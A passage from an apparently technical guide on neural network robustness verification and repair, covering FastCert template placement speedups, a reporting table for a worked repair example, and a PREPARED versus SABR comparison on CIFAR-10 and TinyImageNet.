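FastCert's developers measured how templates affect verification speed, using up to 75,000 queries per image, each allowing changes to a limited set of pixels. Always placing templates at layers 2 and 3 made verification up to 1.91 times as fast on networks where templates often matched, but up to 14% slower on networks where they rarely matched. FastCert first tries 200 sample queries for each image, then chooses the layers or switches templates off. On average, it was 1.13 times as fast as the fixed placement.

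Each template here came from one image and was reused for other queries about that image. An acceptance test with one ℓ∞ ball per image offers little chance for such reuse, so reusing the case tree is the more natural choice.

### What to report

The results of the procedure fit in a short table. The last column describes the repair of the small network with τ = 0.01:

| Entry | What to state | Small network |
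|---|---|---|
| Balls listed | Number, norm, radius and source of the labels | One ℓ∞ ball, radius 0.6 around (0, 0), class A |
| Balls proved | Counts before and after, with "violated" and "unknown" separate | 0 before, 1 after |
| Held-out balls | The same counts for balls chosen before the repair | Of 2, 0 proved before; 1 proved and 1 violated after |
| Earlier proofs | How many the new network still satisfies | 1 of 1 |
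| Drawdown | Data used, loss of accuracy and negative flip rate | No labelled data; 6.9% of the outside inputs considered above changed class |
| Size of edit | Parameters changed, with ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances | Two weights, 0.35 and 0.175 |
| Time | Repair and verification separately, with hardware and limits | Worked by hand |
| Verifier and tolerance | Version, settings, arithmetic and required margin | Exact calculation, τ = 0.01 |

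Omitting an entry can change which method looks better. In Tao and Thakur's CIFAR-10 experiment, described earlier, PREPARED and the loop of SABR training both repaired all 50 listed balls, and the loop was faster. The loop would look better without the drawdown entry, but its drawdown was 22 points, compared with 4 for PREPARED.

On TinyImageNet, PREPARED generalised less to unlisted inputs than the loops did. However, that test used single images, and classifying them correctly doesn't show that the network is robust in the balls around them.
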